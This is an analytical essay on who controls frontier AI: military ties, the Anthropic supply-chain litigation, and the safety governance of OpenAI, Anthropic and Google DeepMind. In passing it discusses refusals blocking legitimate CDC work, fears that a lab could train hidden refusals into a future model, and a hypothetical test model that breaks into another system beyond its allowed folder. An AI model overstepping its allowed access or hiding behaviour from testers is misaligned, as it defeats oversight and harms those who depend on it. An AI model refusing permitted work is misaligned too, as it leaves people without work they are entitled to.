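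In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device after the NSA had reviewed his patent application. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. Most inventors lack such support. The law behind these orders gives the government little control over frontier AI, because it depends mainly on patent applications. A laboratory that keeps a new training method as a trade secret does not send the patent office a description to classify.

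### Executives in uniform and generals on boards

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives into its Reserve as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They were to advise the Army on adopting technology, serving about 120 hours a year, partly from home.

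The obvious objection is a conflict of interest. Palantir was already a major Army supplier, Meta was developing military headsets with Anduril, and OpenAI received its $200 million agreement the same month. The Army replied that the four would take no part in choosing suppliers or in work involving their employers, and would focus on broader questions such as recruiting and training technical staff. Federal law also makes it a crime for an officer to take part personally and substantially in an official matter that affects his finances.

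This reply covers contract awards but not everything the executives might learn. An officer who hears that the Army is unhappy with its logistics software has useful commercial information, even if he never sees a bid. His general advice on what the Army should buy could also favour the kind of product his company sells. But the Army has trouble attracting senior engineers and would get very few if it required them to leave their companies. It could reduce the risk by publishing the four officers' assignments and recusals.

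Detachment 201 gives the Army little control over the companies. Its members must follow lawful orders while on duty, so a general could order Bosworth to write a paper on recruitment, but not to release a Meta model or change a Meta product, because his authority to do those things comes from Meta. If the arrangement leads one side to serve the other's interests, that side is at least as likely to be the Army as the companies.

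Retired officers hold more formal power as company directors. General Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after leaving the NSA, and sits on its safety and security committee. Keith Alexander, an earlier NSA director, joined Amazon's board in 2020. Supporters say such directors understand the foreign intelligence services that try to steal the companies' technology. Critics worry the directors will see government surveillance and military demands as normal.

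A director's legal duty is to the company, and retired generals of the two highest ranks may not lobby the department for two years after they leave. The military keeps some authority over them in principle, because retired career officers who draw a pension remain subject to military law and the government can recall them to duty. Nobody has used this power to influence a company's board, and an attempt would cause a scandal. A shared outlook and old friendships are more plausible influences, though it is hard to tell from outside whether they have changed a particular decision.

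### Resistance inside the companies

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage so that analysts would not have to watch all of it. Google joined as a contractor without telling most of its staff. When the news spread in early 2018, Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Employees answered that better identification could help the military choose targets. Several thousand signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

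In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its Project Maven contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Staff who opposed the contract succeeded partly because their skills were scarce and the contract was worth little to the company. Project Maven continued with other suppliers, and by 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's main Maven contract had risen to about $1.3 billion.

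Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. In April 2026 several hundred employees asked Google's chief executive to refuse classified military work, but the company made its agreement anyway. It had much more to lose by refusing than in 2018, because its competitors had already accepted such work. Google had also dismissed about 50 people in 2024 over protests against a cloud contract with Israel, which may have discouraged others from doing more than writing a letter. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over her company's agreement, but it stayed in place.

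In September 2025 Microsoft said it had cut off some of the storage and AI services it was already providing to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. *The Guardian* and two partner publications had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft said its inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Employees had been protesting for months, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them. The company credited the newspaper's reporting, so the protests may have mattered less than the prospect of further revelations.

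The withdrawal was limited, since Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article. But the company could act because its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so it did not have to decide whether the unit had broken Israeli law. A supplier that had accepted an "any lawful use" clause would have to show that the surveillance was illegal before objecting to it.

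## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause. In February and March 2026, the government responded by trying to exclude the company from work for the military and the rest of the federal government. Two courts have since reached different results on whether it could do so. Most of the known facts come from an order that Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026, after both sides had filed their evidence.

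### Claude Gov and its limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions more reliably, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and making customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov the safeguards only record a risk score for each prompt and can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores.

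Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed more than its commercial policy, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting the model attack people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so if an analyst had used Claude Gov to build files on thousands of Americans, the company would probably have found out only through a whistleblower or a newspaper.

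### The demand for all lawful uses

In September 2025, Anthropic and the department were discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

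Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. He objected to surveillance mainly because AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic is well placed to judge how well its own product works, but the surveillance argument is partly about what the law should allow, on which a company has no special authority. Amodei also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

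Michael later told the court why the department had come to distrust Anthropic. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but an officer during an operation could reasonably see that call as asking a company for permission.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to another military supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic filed in court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Lin found nothing in the record about whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical. Before the department took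 any action, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

### Two opposite threats

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

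The first threat implied that Claude was too risky to keep, even though the second implied that the department needed it. Lin took this as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage. The threats are not strictly contradictory, because an army may need a supplier it distrusts until it finds a replacement. But using the Act would have prolonged that dependence, and a government would not normally order more software from a company it suspected of sabotage.

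The threats make more sense as bargaining. Anthropic told the court that the designation and accompanying bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times what it could lose in a year from the contract alone.

On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

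### From the posts to the paperwork

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, including the Department of War, would have six months to phase it out. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period, but did not name a law that would allow him to compel its help.

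A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also banned every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sewed Army uniforms from using Claude to answer customer emails. It would also have applied to Amazon and Google, military contractors that supply much of Anthropic's computing power. The Treasury and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days.

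On Monday 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum, which contains the government's entire written case for the designation. He claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also argued that the risk had grown because Anthropic was dealing with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The next day Hegseth signed two designations, each under a different statute.

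Anthropic received notices of both determinations on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that it did not receive one of the two full determinations until 19 March, ten days after it went to court.

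### The two statutes

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2011. Lawfare traces it to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware onto classified military networks. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across federal procurement. Both let officials exclude a supplier without the usual procedures if they find that this is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They define a supply-chain risk differently:

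| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the statute protects | National security systems | Information technology bought by federal agencies |
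| Court that reviewed the designation | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld 2–1 (25 September 2026) |

A foreign agent who hides code in a military radio so that it fails in battle would clearly fall under both statutes. A company that openly builds its software to refuse certain tasks is a harder case. It isn't an adversary in the ordinary sense, but § 4713 covers "any person", so whether the company falls under it depends on whether "manipulate" implies bad intent.

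Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges to certain exclusions under the 2018 Act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. Anthropic's challenge to everything else, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, went to Lin.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The most important claim was retaliation under the First Amendment, which required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win if it proved that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

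Lin found much of the evidence of motive in the posts, in which Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". Lin also noted that the department had accepted the two limits for two years without recording any supply-chain concern, and had praised Claude and given the company a Top Secret clearance during that time.

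The second claim concerned due process. Before the government publicly labels a domestic company a security risk and bars it from competing for contracts, it normally has to give the company notice and a chance to reply. Lin relied on a decision about Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker, that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. She thought a reply from Anthropic could have mattered because Michael's memorandum made a basic technical mistake in saying that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation. Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the military's systems, and the government stopped defending the memorandum's assertion after Anthropic explained this in court.

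Lin also found that Hegseth had misused § 3252, which she read as aimed at covert attacks, not at a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. The statute required his letters to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, but they did not. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

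The department could have used ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, and Lin left it free to do so. The department argued that those rules would not keep Claude out of products made by its subcontractors. Lin replied that contractors already face limits on hiring firms that the government has excluded. But the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which arguably include an ordinary Claude subscription, so the department's objection may be stronger than she acknowledged.

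She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed its claims against agencies that had not made a final decision to drop Claude. But she announced a permanent injunction in a separate order and refused to delay it for a week. The government's appeal against her March injunction had been on hold at the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule.

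### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The first decision in Washington went against Anthropic. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military buys AI during a war.

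By the hearing on 19 May, the department had changed its argument. It now said its real concern was that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model before delivery, and that testing might miss them. Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson asked Anthropic's lawyer whether there was any evidence that the company was a bad actor, and called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

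On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), he found that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, so the effect on the product matters, not the supplier's reason. RedState quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". Katsas also saw no conflict with Lin's ruling, because the statute she applied requires an adversary.

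This reading has good support in the text. In 2018 Congress could have reused the word "adversary" from the older statute, but it wrote "any person". An army also cares whether its software works and may not care much why it fails. Against this reading, "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret the last item in a list in light of the others. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed what threats it had in mind.

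Katsas's interpretation could cover much ordinary engineering. A drone maker whose software blocks flights near airports has also arranged how its product operates. On his reading, such a company avoids exclusion only if officials decide that the risk is small or that they have a milder remedy. Henderson objected to this in her dissent. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as writing that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions. The Clearinghouse's summary describes her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the statutory definition, which appears to be an error.

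The majority rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and let it contest the decision afterwards. It considered any procedural failings harmless, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's mind. This is hard to reconcile with the Hesai decision, in which the same court refused to presume that an earlier chance to reply would have made no difference.

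### Punishment for speech or for a refusal?

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a final refusal, so the sequence of events is consistent with either finding.

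Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because two days before that statement he had threatened to designate Anthropic if it did not accept the terms. Anthropic's years of campaigning for AI safety without penalty also support it. The best evidence for Lin's view is the language of the posts and of Michael's memorandum, along with Michael's continued negotiations. It is odd that he was close to signing a new contract with Anthropic if the department believed the company might sabotage its systems.

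Later dealings fit Lin's view too, though less clearly. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Anthropic was offering Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and an agency might trust a model to find flaws in software without trusting it in combat.

Both courts may be partly right, because they reviewed different measures. Anthropic's refusal could explain why the department removed Claude from military systems, but not why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a uniform maker could not buy it. Those broader measures make more sense as punishment, whether for Anthropic's public statements or for the refusal itself.

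### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance or weapons, but can't remove Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The objection is more persuasive when the military can't quickly replace the supplier, because ending the contract could then disrupt operations as much as a veto would.

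Anthropic's strongest argument is compatible with most of this. Elected officials decide how to fight, and a supplier decides what to sell. If they disagree, the government can buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The government does not need to label the supplier a danger to the country, threaten its other customers or make an example of it for speaking publicly. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so not everyone who has run the armed forces sees the company's limits as a threat to civilian control.

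The "veto" was also weaker than the word suggests, because Anthropic could neither monitor nor stop the military's use of Claude. The limits worked only if the department kept to its contract. But if it did, its lawyers would have had to reject lawful uses that Anthropic prohibited.

Based on these arguments, the government has a good case for refusing to buy on Anthropic's terms but a much weaker one for the broader bans. The court rulings roughly match this division. Anthropic can currently sell to other agencies, and contractors can use Claude in work unrelated to the Department of War. The department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

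### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to reply that the statute requires, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

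The government opposed the rehearing petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that he expects the full court to take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These show that the court is willing to act, but they are weak grounds for a prediction because full-court rehearings are rare and we don't know how often the court declined them.

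### Control over training

The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters most to other laboratories because it covers how a company trains its models. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Lin had found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. The two findings are compatible if Lin's applies to models already installed on the military's systems, which Anthropic cannot change, and Katsas's applies to future models, which Anthropic could train to refuse whatever the usage policy prohibits.

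The department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before the military uses it. Testers can give Claude its planned tasks and see whether it refuses. They might miss a refusal that occurs only in an unusual situation, such as an order to fire when the target's identity is in doubt. The government gave Lin no evidence that the tests were inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other, equally opaque AI models.

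The only known case in which Claude's refusals interfered with government work occurred in 2025, when the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that training can accidentally block legitimate government work, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would deliberately make a military model fail.

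For now, the government may exclude a laboratory from defence work because of how it trains its models, even if the laboratory is open about its methods and means well. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether the government can force a laboratory to train a model differently. The courts also did not decide whether training choices are protected speech. Lin based her ruling on what Anthropic and Amodei said, and did not need to consider whether Claude's refusals were also protected speech.

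Accepting the clause might not have ended the dispute. The government told Lin that Anthropic could secretly change a future model whatever rights the contract gave the department. If that is the real worry, no contract can remove it. The department would need to supervise training, much as Soviet military representatives supervised production inside arms factories. Nothing in Lin's account of the negotiations suggests that the department asked to do this. Changing suppliers wouldn't solve the problem either, because OpenAI and Google could also train hidden limits into their models.

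## Who oversees an AI company under civilian corporate governance

The managers and directors of American AI companies still decide how to train their models, within whatever limits civilian law sets. Tracing one decision from the bottom of a company to the top shows roughly how much oversight this involves.

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in three weeks. Testers give the model a programming task and tell it to use only one folder. In 4 runs out of 100, it breaks into another system to finish the task. Fixing the problem would take two months, and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

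### From the testers to the chief executive

The testers can report the result but can't block the release, and their managers can dismiss them. Their main way to put pressure on the company is to resign and say why. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety research, did so in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that he accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". A public resignation embarrasses a company, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next release.

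At OpenAI the result would then go to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, this group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It makes a recommendation, and Sam Altman, the chief executive and the boss of everyone who has handled the result so far, decides or designates someone else to decide.

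OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, can review decisions by the chief executive, Sam Altman. When the board set up the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four leaders (OpenAI, 2024), so he would have helped review his own decisions. He left the committee that September.

### OpenAI's foundation

Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation held only 26 per cent of the Group's shares when the restructuring closed, with about 27 per cent held by Microsoft and the rest by employees and other investors.

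On paper, the Group's board can dismiss Altman and the Foundation can dismiss the Group's board. But the two boards have almost entirely the same members, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be removing themselves from the Group's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation has since appointed a second such director, Paul Christiano, who has also joined the committee.

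The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can halt a release. When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They should therefore disregard the sales OpenAI would lose by waiting two months. In May 2026 Kolter testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

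His testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power, though he gave few details about when and why the committee had used it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups critical of OpenAI, found no public sign that the committee's part-time members have their own staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval rights or disclosed whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon agreement. In terms of Feaver's model, the committee can punish a bad decision but may be unlikely to detect one.

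### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's directors answer mainly to the holders of two special shares. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can use the share to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The other belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, this share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast these votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

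A failed safety test could reach the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both as directors.

If Amodei insisted on releasing the model, the trust could not directly dismiss him as chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). It would have to rely on its four directors to vote him out, or replace them with people who would. Even this would have been difficult in early October 2026, because one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and, as loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the chief executive could break ties on the board. If the board had split three to three, Amodei might have had the deciding vote on his own dismissal, unless conflict-of-interest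 rules prevented it.

The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, so the company has some influence over who oversees it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. But the founders can't overrule it alone, so a trust that wanted to stop a release would have a fair chance if the staff agreed.

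### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a laboratory within Alphabet and has no foundation or trust above it. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. Pichai can overrule or dismiss Hassabis, and Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold a majority of the votes that elect the board.

In our example, an internal safety council would review the failed test. If Hassabis wanted to wait two months and Pichai did not, Pichai would overrule him. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but they gave up in 2021. Google had reportedly promised them during the sale that it would not use their technology for military purposes. Its present military contracts suggest that such a promise does little to constrain a parent company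 that later changes its policy.

A large owner has some advantages. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a delayed model hurts it less than it would hurt a company that sells little besides AI. Alphabet also has more to lose if an unsafe model damages Google's reputation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the laboratory's chief executive | The Group's board | The board | Alphabet's chief executive |
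| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation | The trust chooses four; the founders' share decides the rest | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Page and Brin have a majority of votes |
| Who chooses those who control the board | The Foundation's directors choose their successors | The trustees choose their successors | Nobody; Page and Brin own their shares |

### What investors can do

Ordinary investors cannot outvote the people who control these companies, but they can sell their shares or decline to lend more money. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion and has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A company with such commitments needs to keep investors' confidence.

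Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month. If holding back the model for two months cost the company a tenth of its revenue, it would lose

0.1 × 2 × 5.65 = $1.13 billion,

about twice its operating loss for that quarter. The board of a public benefit corporation may accept this loss for the sake of safety, but it doesn't have to. The law tells directors to balance profit against the public benefit without fixing how much weight each one gets. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over that balance, so members of the public whom the model might harm cannot.

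Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), says Twitter's directors had to sell to Musk because he offered far more than the company was worth, even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. This structure protects directors who want to put the public first, but it does much less to constrain those who don't.

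### Attorneys general, regulators and courts

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have unusual power over OpenAI because it began as a charity and they supervise charitable assets. They secured 20 concessions before letting it restructure, including the committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly and give them 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Neither Anthropic nor Google is controlled by a charity, so the attorneys general have no comparable way to shape their boards.

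California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, less than a thousandth of what the two-month delay in the example would cost Anthropic. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to ask permission before it releases a model.

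SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, which gives the company a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The newer framework leaves out the older one's commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities. It also largely concerns models that OpenAI has released, while the older one covers models in use inside the company. OpenAI still has the Preparedness Framework, but it faces penalties under SB 53 for breaking the newer one.

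The EU AI Act gives more power to its regulator, the European Commission, which can demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, test them, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of revenue from just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, close to the cost of the delay. But the Commission only gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026, so nobody knows how willing it will be to use it.

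In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Advertising a safety test and then ignoring the result might qualify. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October to keep the United States ahead in AI, so he has a reason not to slow the companies down.

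Courts usually become involved after something has gone wrong. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies built models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. Lawsuits can be useful even when the plaintiffs lose, because witnesses must answer questions under oath. Musk's lawsuit is the only reason the public learned about the two delays that Kolter's committee had requested.

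### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls and work with independent auditors, who would assess whether their AI systems work as intended. They also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

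That promise covers the model in the example, which broke into another system in 4 of 100 runs. An auditor who saw the test results would presumably conclude that the model did not work as intended. But the company could still release it, because the accord has no penalties and nobody can enforce it in court as a contract.

The best argument for the accord is that it was faster than legislation, since Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI. A signed promise also gives auditors and employees something specific to hold their company to, and it could gain some legal force if the FTC treated breaking it as deception. The administration has shown little interest in this kind of enforcement. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The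 government has been firmer about military access, where its contracts must permit any lawful use.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had clear legal authority to do this because a nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's directors had no legal duty to investors.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. After the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

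The directors used their formal power, but the check failed because they couldn't withstand the consequences. Altman's supporters could threaten to leave an organisation that could not easily replace them, which was the same kind of leverage Hindenburg and Ludendorff had over the German emperor. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The directors weakened their position by never explaining clearly what Altman had done. A better-prepared board might have won, or the employees may have been right and the directors mistaken.

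OpenAI's new structure doesn't remove this weakness. The Foundation can replace directors, but it can't make the staff work for Altman's successor. The Safety and Security Committee is probably in a stronger position when it makes a narrower decision, such as delaying one model, because few employees would resign over a two-month wait.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was training. It dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

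Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be no safer. This is reasonable, but the same reasoning applied when Anthropic made the pledge. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are close behind, since a company with a long lead can slow down without losing much. The new policy no longer holds Anthropic to that promise when competitors are close.

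No outside body could hold Anthropic to the pledge. The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, and there is no public sign that the trustees tried to prevent the change. The new policy, which gave the company more freedom on development, took effect on the same day that Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use, though I know of no evidence that one caused the other. The company resisted the government on surveillance and weapons that same week.

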